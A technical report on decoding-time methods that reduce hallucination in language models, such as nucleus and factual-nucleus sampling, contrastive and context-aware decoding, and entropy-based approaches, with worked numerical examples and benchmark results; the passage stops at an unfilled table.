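# Decoding-time methods for reducing hallucination in language models

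## How a model chooses its next word, and where unsupported content enters

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks one. Decoding-time methods for reducing hallucination change only this procedure and leave the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. They aim to produce fewer claims that are false or that a supplied document does not support. Most of them compute a second prediction and adjust the choice based on where it differs from the model's own.

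Decoding-time methods are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Wang, Xu and colleagues point out in *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, that retraining a model with tens of billions of parameters takes a great deal of computing power. A new decoding rule works on the existing model. Because the rule leaves the model unchanged, it has only the model's probabilities to work with, so its success depends a lot on how the unsupported content got into them.

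### From scores to text

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word ("unicorn", for instance, may be split into "unic" and "orn"). It predicts each token from the prompt and the prefix, which is the text generated so far. Each new token joins the prefix, so a wrong name in the first sentence becomes part of the input for the second.

Suppose a prompt contains an old newspaper article that names Lindqvist as mayor of a town, followed by the question of who the mayor is. Okafor has since become mayor. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The logits are 9.31 for "Lindqvist", 9.18 for "Okafor", 7.17 for "Moreau", a local councillor, and 3.09 for "teapot". (The numbers are invented, each word counts as one token, and the example ignores the rest of the vocabulary.) The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by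 raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The four probabilities are 0.50, 0.44, 0.059 and 0.001, in the same order. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all four logits would not change them.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "Lindqvist". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "Okafor" comes up in about 44 runs out of 100 and "teapot" in one out of 1,000. The decoder can adjust these probabilities by dividing every logit by a temperature before applying softmax. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the leading tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the four probabilities become roughly 0.56, 0.43, 0.008 and 0.000002, which makes "teapot" extremely unlikely but leaves the two mayors' names close in probability.

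Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, instead keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It rescales those probabilities to sum to 1 and draws from the set. With p at 0.9, it keeps "Lindqvist" and "Okafor", whose probabilities add up to 0.94, and drops the other two words. After rescaling, "Lindqvist" has about a 53% chance of being drawn and "Okafor" about 47%.

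Decoders keep some randomness because always favoring the most probable text can lead to repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2 Large with and without randomness in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, the paper that proposed nucleus sampling. Beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable, got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. They also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, which makes such loops hard to leave. Unrestricted sampling produced gibberish, which they blamed on the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together receive too much probability.

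*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) gives some theoretical support for cutting the tail. It proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero probability in the true distribution, which the model approximates. For hallucination, this guarantee is weak. People often write down popular misconceptions, so misconceptions have substantial probability in that distribution.

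### Faithfulness and factuality

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from factuality using an article that names a former mayor, Lindqvist, as mayor. If a model is asked who the mayor is, "Lindqvist" is faithful because it agrees with the article, while "Okafor" is factual because Okafor is the current mayor, though nothing in the article supports that answer. If the question were who the mayor is according to the article, "Lindqvist" would be fully correct, so whether an answer is correct depends on the task.

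Older work on summarization and translation mostly used the first standard, faithfulness to the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) treats faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination and divides unfaithful content into two kinds. One kind contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary says 2021. The other kind can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source, and may well be true. Once people began asking chatbots questions with no document attached, errors about the world became the main concern. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) accordingly lists factuality hallucination, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone, alongside faithfulness hallucination. Here, "hallucination" means content that the given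 source does not support or that is contrary to fact. The distinction matters when a result concerns only one of these, because a method can reduce one while increasing the other.

### Three causes of an unsupported token

The simplest cause of unsupported content is that the model gives the right token the highest probability, but sampling picks another. The risk grows with the length of the text. If each draw has a 1% chance of producing a bad token, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Changing the decoding method can fix these errors because the sampling step causes them.

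Chance in choosing words accounts for only part of the problem. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had a model with 530 billion parameters continue factually correct prompts. They measured the share of named entities (people, places, organisations and so on) in its output that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The share was 33.3% with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and 20.9% with greedy decoding, so removing chance altogether eliminated a little over a third of these errors. Even this comparison favours greedy decoding, which scored about 16% on their measure of repetition against 0.1% for sampling, because a text that keeps repeating one sentence has fewer occasions to get a new name wrong.

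A second cause is that the model underuses evidence it has been given. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a document stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many times Argentina had won. LLaMA answered "Two", which had been right before 2022. How often this happens depends on the model. Joren (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sorted errors by whether the supplied text contained enough information for an answer. Larger models such as GPT-4o did very well when the text was sufficient but often answered wrongly when it was not. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often erred or declined to answer even when the text was sufficient.

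Decoding methods may well help here, because the document has usually raised the probability of the right token, but not by enough. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the document shows which tokens the document made more or less likely, and a decoder can then amplify those changes. If the document has not changed the probabilities at all, this leaves the prediction as it was.

The third cause is that the model lacks the fact. Reweighting probabilities cannot supply a name that the model does not connect with the question. At best, a decoder can favour "I don't know" over a guess, though this may conflict with training and scoring if they reward guessing. Otherwise, the fact has to come from outside the model.

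A fact the model never stored is hard to distinguish from one it stored but fails to retrieve. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article text that preceded it. By that test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25 to 33% of them.

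Both figures have limits. A model counted as recalling a fact only if it answered four questions correctly. Two of them reversed the article's order, for example by going from the club to the band when the article goes from the band to the club, so a model could fail on a fact it often gets right. Wikipedia is also among the most heavily used training texts, so 98% is a poor guide to what the models have stored about obscure subjects, such as a small town's mayor.

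Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, drew the line with a different test, on two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They repeated questions that a model had answered wrongly, varying the wording, instructions and decoding settings without adding information. In 62% of cases, at least one variant produced the correct answer. In 36%, none did and the model never expressed doubt. When the instructions included one that invited the model to admit uncertainty, it did so in most of this second group.

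They then ran published hallucination methods on the original questions. The seven methods that rely on uncertainty estimates corrected, on average, 29.5% of the recoverable errors they flagged and 3.9% of the persistent ones. Methods that act during generation, including one that contrasts layers of the network, also corrected almost none of the persistent errors, while methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20%. This result follows partly from the definition of a persistent error, which is one that several decoding settings failed to fix. But those settings were ordinary changes of temperature and top-p, and the tested methods do more than that. For models of this size, the result is the best available estimate of what decoding can fix, which is a majority of errors in principle but only a minority of those in practice.

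This scheme fits badly when a model has learned the falsehood itself. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asked versions of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but useless reply about glass. The researchers used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause the error. Comparing the model's prediction with a second one helps here only if the second gives the superstition a higher probability than the first does. If the second comes from a smaller model that never learned the superstition, the comparison would make the false answer more likely.

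### The contrast formula

Most of the methods share one piece of arithmetic. The model's own prediction is p_main, and the second next-token distribution, the reference distribution, is p_reference. Each candidate token w gets the score

`score(w) = (1 + alpha) log p_main(w) - alpha log p_reference(w)`

and a softmax over the scores gives the new probabilities. The number alpha is the contrast strength. At zero the reference distribution drops out and ordinary decoding remains. Shi and colleagues used this form with the document removed to make the reference distribution. They set alpha to 0.5 for summarization and to 1 for questions where the document conflicts with what the model learned. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same form with a smaller model as the reference. They also rewrote it in a way that is easier to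 read: the new probability is proportional to

`p_main(w) × (p_main(w) / p_reference(w))^alpha`

A token therefore gains probability when the main prediction favours it more than the reference distribution does, and loses probability when the main prediction favours it less. The change depends on the logit gap, which is the token's logit in the main prediction minus its logit in the reference distribution. Log probabilities can be used instead of logits, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the output of softmax.

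In the mayor example, the reference distribution is the same model's prediction without the newspaper article, and we assume the model remembers Okafor from its training. With alpha = 1, the formula reduces to p_main squared divided by p_reference.

| Word | p_main | p_reference | p_main² / p_reference | New probability | New probability with beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 19% | 88% |
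| Okafor | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 3% | 11% |
| Moreau | 0.059 | about 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| teapot | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 10 | 78% | discarded |

"Teapot" ranks first. Both distributions give it a very low probability, but the reference distribution's is 10,000 times lower, and a ratio doesn't reflect how small the two numbers are. The result depends heavily on the contrast strength. At alpha = 0.5, the word would get about 6%, which is still sixty times its original probability.

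*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in real models. When a large model was contrasted with a small one in the middle of a sentence about Barack Obama, the token "NetMessage" had the highest contrast, although the large model had given it a probability of three in a billion. The paper's remedy, the plausibility constraint, discards every token whose probability in the main prediction is below a fraction beta of the top token's before making any comparison. (The paper calls this fraction alpha, as do O'Brien and Lewis, who use beta for what is called alpha here.) With the usual value of 0.1, the cut-off in the example is 0.05, so "Teapot" is discarded, "Moreau" narrowly stays, and "Lindqvist" ends up with a probability of 88%.

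The constraint also prevents the opposite failure. After "unic", the token "orn" has a probability near 0.99 in both the large and the small model, so the contrast between them is close to zero and worse continuations can score higher. Li and colleagues' method was more prone to this than later methods that use the common formula, because its score was only the difference between the two models' log probabilities. Under the constraint, when a token has a probability of 0.99, no other token passes the cut-off, so that token is chosen regardless of the contrast.

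That protection also extends to wrong tokens. If the top token holds more than 1 / (1 + beta) of the probability, which is 91% when beta is 0.1, no other token can reach the threshold, so the contrast cannot change the choice. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which a model had the correct answer stored but still gave a wrong one with high certainty, and found them at rates between 9% and 43%. The top token may not pass 91% in all of these cases, but where it does, no method that keeps the usual constraint can correct the error.

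In the example, the contrast made the answer more faithful to the article but pushed it away from the truth, because "Lindqvist" comes from the article, which is out of date. If the main prediction had favoured "Okafor" by 0.50 to 0.44, greedy decoding would have correctly named the current mayor, but the contrast would have overturned that and put "Lindqvist" at 82%. Huang similarly notes that when a passage contains a wrong date, the token that depends most on the passage may be that date. The formula boosts whatever distinguishes the main prediction from the reference, and whether that is true depends entirely on how the reference distribution was built.

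### Benchmarks, and the other sense of "reference"

In the older literature on text generation, a "reference" is a text that people treat as a correct answer, such as a human-written summary. This report calls such a text a reference output, to distinguish it from a reference distribution. A reference output is correct only by convention. Ji and colleagues describe data sets in which it contains information that the source lacks, and a model trained on these pairs of sources and outputs can learn to add unsupported details.

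Three benchmarks for text come up repeatedly. TruthfulQA, by Lin and colleagues, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with true and false reference answers. It scores truthfulness and informativeness separately, and "No comment" counts as truthful, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by never answering. In 2021 the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions and both truthful and informative on 21%, while a human participant scored 94% and 87%. The two scores can move in opposite directions. Huang cites a decoding method that raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 31.7% to 49.1% but lowered the share that were truthful from 62.5% to 56.4%, because the model answered more questions and some of the additional answers were false.

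*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) broke biographies written by language models into short statements with one piece of information each, and computed the percentage that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time and made more errors towards the end of a text. The score measures precision only, so a model can raise it by writing less.

FactualityPrompts, from Lee and colleagues, gives a model a true or a false sentence to continue. It measures the share of named entities missing from the relevant Wikipedia article and the share of continuations that a separate model judges to follow from a retrieved Wikipedia sentence. Both measures correlated strongly with an expert's fact-checking (about 0.8 in absolute value) and less strongly with a majority vote that included ordinary annotators (just under 0.5). A correct name that the article omits counts as an error, so this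 benchmark, like FActScore, measures support in Wikipedia as a proxy for truth.

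## The view that randomness and uncertainty are the problem

The simplest way to reduce hallucination at decoding time needs no reference distribution. A model usually gives one token most of the probability when it has learned a fact well, but spreads the probability over several candidates, most of them wrong, when it has not. Sampling can then pick any of them. On this view, the decoder only needs to sample less randomly where the prediction is uncertain.

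Language models do tend to make more errors when they are more uncertain. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads. (The prediction in the mayor example has an entropy of 0.88, while four equally likely words would give 1.39.) They ran four image-captioning models and checked by hand whether the verbs in the captions fitted the pictures. At most 3% of the verbs were wrong where the entropy was 0.8 or less, compared with 22% to 44%, depending on the model, where it was above 4. They also had a model describe tables from Wikipedia. Of the 5% of sentences with the lowest average entropy, 99% were faithful to the table, compared with 41% of the 5% with the highest.

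Greedy decoding removes randomness by always choosing the most probable next token. Lee and colleagues found that it produced fewer unsupported names than nucleus sampling at all five model sizes they tried, from 126 million parameters up. Several contrastive methods for images also fail to beat it. But greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, so researchers have looked for ways to reduce randomness only where doing so helps.

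### Less randomness later in the sentence

Lee and colleagues proposed being most cautious towards the end of a sentence. Their example is a false sentence that a model wrote about an actor, "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister." The first four words cannot be false by themselves. The error comes in with the words that complete them, when few continuations would be true. Factual-nucleus sampling therefore begins each sentence with an ordinary nucleus and shrinks it at every token:

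`p_t = max(omega, p × lambda^(t-1))`

Here p_t is the nucleus threshold for the t-th token of the sentence, lambda is the rate of decay, and omega is a floor that keeps the method from turning into greedy decoding. After each full stop, t resets to 1. With p = 0.9, lambda = 0.9 and omega = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token and 0.59 for the fifth, and it reaches the floor at the twelfth.

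The threshold depends only on a word's position in the sentence, which is a rough guide to where the facts are. In the sentence "The mayor of the town is Lindqvist", the name is the seventh word, and the threshold has dropped to 0.48. "Lindqvist" has a probability of 0.50, so it is the only word in the nucleus and the sampler always picks it. If the answer starts with the name instead, the threshold is still 0.9, and "Okafor" comes up 47% of the time, as in ordinary nucleus sampling.

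Lee and colleagues tested each part of the rule on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives their results for continuations of true sentences. Diversity is the share of four-token sequences that are distinct across ten continuations of the same prompt.

| Decoding | Names not in the Wikipedia article | Continuations that Wikipedia supports | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
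| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Shrinking nucleus | 41.1% | 10.8% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| With reset at each sentence | 41.5% | 10.3% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| With reset and a floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| With reset and a floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 0.78 | 1.2% |

The shrinking nucleus gets most of greedy decoding's advantage on names but also most of its repetition. The reset removes two thirds of the repetition and loses almost none of the advantage on names. Greedy decoding produces the same continuation ten times, which caps its diversity score at about 0.1. Wikipedia itself, which scores 0.77, is a fairer comparison. The setting closest to that score, with a floor of 0.7, keeps only half of greedy decoding's advantage on names.

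A user could also simply set p to a lower fixed value. Lee and colleagues tried fixed values down to 0.3 and found that factual-nucleus sampling made fewer errors at the same diversity. In *REAL Sampling*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2025) later made the comparison on a 6.9-billion-parameter model and found that factual-nucleus sampling had an advantage only when diversity was low. They also doubt that the assumption about sentence endings holds for some other languages or for computer code.

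### Two kinds of uncertainty

A decoder could base its adjustments on entropy instead of position. But high entropy is often harmless, since a caption can begin in many correct ways. Xiao and Wang therefore distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when several words would do equally well, while epistemic uncertainty arises when the model has not learned enough to make a confident prediction.

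To separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, they trained five versions of each model and compared the predictions. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the separate predictions. The epistemic part is the entropy of the pooled prediction minus this average. Suppose three models choose among three tokens. If each model gives every token a third, the pooled entropy is 1.10 and all of it is aleatoric. If each model instead gives 98% to a different token, the pooled prediction is still a third each, with the same entropy of 1.10, but 0.99 of it is now epistemic because the models are individually confident and disagree.

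Uncertainty-aware beam search subtracts a penalty from the usual score of each candidate text:

`score = log probability - weight × uncertainty`

For one of the captioning models, a heavy penalty on epistemic uncertainty cut the share of hallucinated objects from 5.5% to 3.6%. The captions also mentioned fewer objects overall (6,493 instead of 7,328), so they contained about 170 fewer hallucinated objects and about 670 fewer correct ones. A heavy penalty on aleatoric uncertainty cut the share only to 4.1%, and 28% of the captions became generic text such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for".

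The results on tables are weaker. A moderate penalty raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84%, but lowered the share of fluent ones from 92% to 83%. Doubling the penalty reduced faithfulness to 80% and fluency to 73%. Xiao and Wang judged only 100 sentences per setting, so the five-point gain could easily be due to chance. The method also needs five trained models, which was practical for small captioning systems but would take a great deal of compute for a large language model.

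### Estimating how uncertain the model ought to be

REAL sampling, by Chang and colleagues, addresses the same problem with a small extra model. A language model's prediction may be equally spread out when it names a film's screenwriter and when it starts a new sentence. A wide nucleus risks hallucination only in the first case, because a film usually has only one or two screenwriters, while a sentence can start in hundreds of ways. The method estimates how much uncertainty the text itself justifies and treats any excess as a risk of hallucination.

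The estimate relies on how entropy changes with model size. Chang and colleagues ran seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. On average, entropy fell as the models got larger. If it falls steeply with model size at some point in a text, a still larger model would presumably be more certain, so the largest available model is less certain than it could be. If all seven models are about equally uncertain, many continuations are probably fine. Chang and colleagues fit a curve to the seven entropies and extend it to an infinitely large model to get the asymptotic entropy, the uncertainty that would remain at that size.

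Running seven models at every step would be slow, and the curve for any single point is noisy. So Chang and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model to predict the curve from the preceding text. They used ten million lines from Wikipedia and the web, and nobody had to label any statement as true or false. During generation, this small model reads the last 40 tokens and predicts both the large model's entropy and the asymptotic entropy. The difference between them, called the residual entropy, sets the nucleus threshold:

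`threshold = exp(-residual entropy / T)`

T controls the overall level of caution. At T = 1, a residual entropy of 0 gives a threshold of 1, which lets every token through. Residual entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 give thresholds of 0.61 and 0.22.

Chang and colleagues prove that at T = 1 this threshold excludes every false token if the residual entropy is exact and the model's top tokens are true and in the right proportions. The proof therefore doesn't cover cases where the most probable token is false. The guarantee also weakens as T rises. In their human evaluation they set T to 2. At that setting, if true tokens hold half the probability, the theorem allows a threshold of up to 0.71, which can let false tokens in.

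Another weakness of the extrapolation is that an infinitely large model trained on the same text would not necessarily be right. The largest GPT-3 model repeated the superstition about broken mirrors, although the smallest did not. If larger models are more certain of a misconception, the residual entropy will be high, the threshold will drop, and the decoder will choose the misconception more often.

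On the FactualityPrompts benchmark, REAL sampling produced more factual text than nucleus sampling and the other methods that cut off improbable tokens, at the same level of diversity. It also helped OPT and OpenLLaMA2, even though the small model had learned only from Pythia, a different model family. Generation took 11% longer. Subtracting the asymptotic entropy improved the results, but even without that step, the small model's entropy estimate worked much better than the large model's actual entropy. The small model may therefore help largely by learning where a specific name or number should come next. For instance, it predicted a high risk of hallucination just before "New" when that word began a name.

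Human judges saw less of a difference. Two workers rated continuations of each of 100 prompts. On factuality, REAL sampling beat nucleus sampling in 26% of comparisons, lost in 20.5% and tied in the rest, but the lead was not statistically significant. Contrastive decoding, which does use a reference distribution, beat REAL sampling on factuality by 31% to 22.5%, which was not significant either. Only the two methods combined had a significant lead over nucleus sampling, 35.5% to 21.5%. In the automatic tests, too, it was the combination that produced fewer errors than greedy decoding while staying more diverse than nucleus sampling with p = 0.5. These results count against the view that caution alone is enough. Chang and colleagues later extrapolated whole distributions in a method called asymptotic probability decoding.

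### Checking text during generation

Some newer methods generate candidates and check them before continuing. *Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) does this in three stages. The first stage scores each candidate token, giving 40% of the weight to its probability and 60% to how well it fits the text so far. To measure fit, the method compares the token's hidden state (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) with the average hidden state of the tokens already accepted. It discards tokens that score below 0.4.

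The second stage groups the surviving tokens into segments and scores each segment on its tokens, its fluency and how well it matches the input. It keeps segments that score 0.75 or more and discards those below 0.55. For segments in between, the model rewrites the weakest token and its two neighbours, up to three times. The last stage assembles the segments into an answer and scores the whole. If the score is below 0.7, the method tries again, and after two unsuccessful rounds it returns "cannot answer".

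Zhu and colleagues tested this on seven sets of questions about supplied texts, using F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference output. Average F1 rose from 28.3 to 51.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 44.3 to 54.0 for Qwen3 8B. The best competing methods reached 34.7 and 45.8.

The checks do not account for all of these large gains. Token-Guard also uses instructions written for each data set, and removing these lowered its average F1 on two of the sets from 56.2 to 43.9. Removing the token scores lowered it further, to 37.3. Token-Guard does not always outperform simpler methods. With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, it scored 15.7 on RAGTruth, a data set with long passages, while asking the model to reason step by step scored 32.7.

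Token-Guard averaged 113 seconds and about 12,000 tokens per question, compared with 10 seconds and under 800 tokens for step-by-step reasoning. On questions about Covid-19 it took five minutes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot make up for missing knowledge. It may also struggle to tell similar names apart, since the wrong mayor's name probably fits the text about as well as the right one.

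*Listen to the Layers* (Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check called CoCoA that needs less compute. CoCoA decodes greedily until at least two candidate tokens have fairly similar probabilities, then writes a short continuation from each and compares them. It lowers a continuation's score for being improbable, and lowers it further if the hidden states change a lot from layer to layer in the middle third of the network. The idea is that a fact the model retrieves successfully should have a stable representation there.

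CoCoA takes about 1.3 times as long per token as greedy decoding. On TruthfulQA, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's truthfulness from 66% to 80% and its informativeness from 57% to 63%. Truthfulness reached 76% without the layer penalty, so most of the gain came from comparing whole continuations. Informativeness improved only with the penalty. Results on other models were mixed. Qwen 2.5 14B became more truthful mainly by declining to comment on more of the questions (37%, up from 22.5%), and its informativeness fell from 62% to 54%.

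### When the most probable token is wrong

Narrowing the nucleus doesn't change the ranking of tokens by probability. Even a method that narrows it at the right moments can do no more than pick the most probable token. If that token is wrong, always picking it loses the correct answers that sampling would sometimes give. In the mayor example, sampling names the current mayor 44% of the time, while greedy decoding never does.

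Lee and colleagues found that some of the errors their largest model still made under greedy decoding were mix-ups between similar names. For example, it credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. Other errors were inventions, like the Lutheran minister. They then trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia, putting the article's title before each sentence and training only on the second half of the sentence. With ordinary nucleus sampling, 31.6% of the names in its output were unsupported, compared with 39.9% for the original model under greedy decoding. This comparison overstates the benefit of the training, because the benchmark also checks names against Wikipedia.

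Wrong top tokens matter more when the model is certain of them. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They picked trivia questions that a model answered correctly every time, then asked them again after a short introduction, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project. The introduction made models answer some of them wrongly under greedy decoding. For each measure of certainty, they then chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

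Instruction tuning made Mistral 7B more certain of its wrong answers. In the base version, about 20% of wrong answers began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% began with a token at 0.9 or above. In those cases, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only the wrong token. The larger of two Gemma models was no less certain of its errors than the smaller. The models were able to answer all of these questions, so the right token was available, but more cautious sampling could not select it.

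Fabrication also persists without randomness when a model has documents to work from. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, gave 35 open-weight models artificial documents and asked some questions about things the documents never mention. At temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, GLM 4.5 made up answers to under 2% of these questions, and DeepSeek V3 made up answers to about 29%.

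Roig also compared temperature 0 with three higher settings, across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them but the fewest fabrications in only 47%, which Roig takes as evidence that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination. This is weak evidence, because the other 53% is split among three settings, and zero would come first only about a quarter of the time if temperature made no difference. Temperature had little effect in these tests. With the shortest documents, the best and worst temperatures for a model typically differed by about 2 percentage points in accuracy, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70.

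### The cost in variety

Reducing randomness has drawbacks even when the top token is right. Some of the models in Roig's tests fell into endless loops much more often at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, in the worst case 48 times as often. Reducing randomness also makes responses less varied. Chang and colleagues point out that many users like to choose among several responses, and that some reasoning methods work better when the sampled answers differ.

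How much variety a text should have depends on the task. REAL sampling did about as well as nucleus sampling at completing short stories, where an invented name does no harm. In a biography, some of the variety a method removes consists of errors. Diversity scores rate ten different wrong birthplaces as more diverse than the correct one repeated ten times, so removing errors will often be enough to lower a method's score.

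## The view that the model should be compared with itself without the evidence

If a model has a source to work from, such as an article to summarize, a decoder can compute each prediction a second time with the source removed, then favour the tokens that the source made more probable. If a token is just as probable without the source, the model is predicting it from its language prior, meaning from wording and common co-occurrence alone. Unlike more cautious sampling, this comparison can change which token ranks first. Researchers have applied the same idea to images by removing or distorting the picture, but it was developed largely on text.

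### Finding unsupported words with two models

In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) used an early version of the comparison to look for errors in training data. The data set, WikiBio, pairs tables of facts about people with sentences from their Wikipedia biographies. About 62% of the sentences contain information that the table lacks, and a model trained on them learns to add such information itself. Filippova trained two models with the same architecture, a source-aware model that received the table and the sentence so far, and a source-blind model that received only the sentence so far.

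Suppose a table gives someone's profession as writer but lists no nationality, and the sentence contains "a French writer". After "a", the source-aware model puts most of its probability on "writer". The source-blind model spreads its probability over many continuations, including nationalities, so it gives "French" a higher probability than the source-aware model does, which marks the word as unsupported. The pattern reverses for a birth month listed in the table, because the source-aware model puts most of its probability on the right month while the source-blind model gives all twelve about the same probability.

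Filippova scored each sentence by the share of its tokens that the source-aware model failed to predict and to which the source-blind model assigned a higher probability. She divided the scores into five levels, trained a new model with the level added to each input, and set it to the lowest level when generating. Human raters judged 66% of the sentences faithful, up from 51% without the levels, and the sentences covered as many facts from the table as before.

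Counting the words missing from the table scored higher on faithfulness (76%), but the resulting sentences covered slightly fewer facts. Word counting also penalizes reasonable inferences. It gave a high hallucination score to a sentence calling a man a footballer and manager, because the table had no field for his occupation. The clubs listed in the table made both words predictable, and the two-model comparison gave the sentence a score of zero.

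### Penalizing what the model expects anyway

van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, brought the comparison into decoding. They used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the source changes a token's probability:

`PMI(w) = log p(w | source, prefix) - log p(w | prefix)`

It is zero if the source makes no difference and positive if the source makes the token more probable. Their decoder normally ranks tokens by log p_main. When the entropy of the main prediction reaches a threshold, it switches to

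`score(w) = log p_main(w) - lambda × log p_reference(w)`

Lambda sets the strength of the penalty, and the reference distribution comes from a separate language model that does not receive the article being summarized.

The threshold follows from their explanation of hallucination. They suspect that a summarizer falls back on words that were frequent in its training data when it is unsure how to continue. If so, the penalty is useful only at uncertain steps. At other steps it can do harm, because many words that a good summary needs, such as "the", are also highly probable without the source text. Applying the penalty at every step lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference output, by 3.1%, compared with about 1% when the threshold was used.

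They checked the link with uncertainty on 500 summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. For one of their two summarizers, the average entropy was 3.11 at the first token of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported tokens. At the later tokens of unsupported passages it was only 2.45, presumably because the rest of a wrong name is easy to predict once it has begun. A decoder guided by entropy therefore has to detect the error at its first token.

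The evidence that the method reduces hallucination is weak. Van der Poel and colleagues tested it on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. One automatic measure of faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for the weaker summarizer and from 0.126 to 0.128 for the stronger one. Another fell from 0.221 to 0.193 for the weaker summarizer and from 0.232 to 0.227 for the stronger one. They trust the first measure more because its classifier was trained on XSum, but they had no human judgments of the new summaries. They also found that the method lowered the scores of unsupported words more than those of supported ones, but they had used the same 500 summaries to choose its settings, partly to lower the scores of unsupported words.

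An entropy threshold can also miss the steps where the source matters most. The threshold was set at about 3.6 for both summarizers. In the mayor example, the entropy is 0.88 because only two names are likely, so the decoder would skip the comparison and rank the names as usual.

### Context-aware decoding

Shi and colleagues removed the threshold and the separate language model. In context-aware decoding, the same model makes both predictions at every step, once with the document and once with only the question and the prefix. Shi and colleagues derive the formula by starting from the ordinary prediction and weighting each token by its mutual information with the document:

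`p_new(w) is proportional to p_main(w) × exp(alpha × PMI(w))`

Since PMI is the logarithm of p_main / p_reference, the last factor equals (p_main / p_reference)^alpha, which gives the contrast formula.

Dividing the formula's score by 1 + alpha does not affect the ranking of tokens and makes it easier to compare with the earlier method:

`log p_main(w) - (alpha / (1 + alpha)) × log p_reference(w)`

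An alpha of 1 therefore ranks tokens the same way as a lambda of 0.5, and an alpha of 0.5 corresponds to a lambda of one third. Van der Poel and colleagues chose lambdas of 0.13 and 0.66, one below and one above both of these values. If the two methods use the same reference distribution, they differ mainly in when they act.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models from four families. They measured the faithfulness of news summaries with FactKB, a classifier trained to predict whether a summary agrees with its article. For question answering, they used Natural Questions, where the document contains the answer, and NQ-Swap, which replaces that answer in the document with a different name. The model should then give the new name, even if it learned the old one in training. They also used MemoTrap, where the model is instructed to give a well-known saying an unusual ending, such as "Better late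 than early", and the instruction serves as the evidence in place of a document. The table shows results for the largest model in each family, with ordinary decoding before the arrow and context-aware decoding after it.

| Model | FactKB, CNN/Daily Mail | FactKB, XSum | Natural Questions | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
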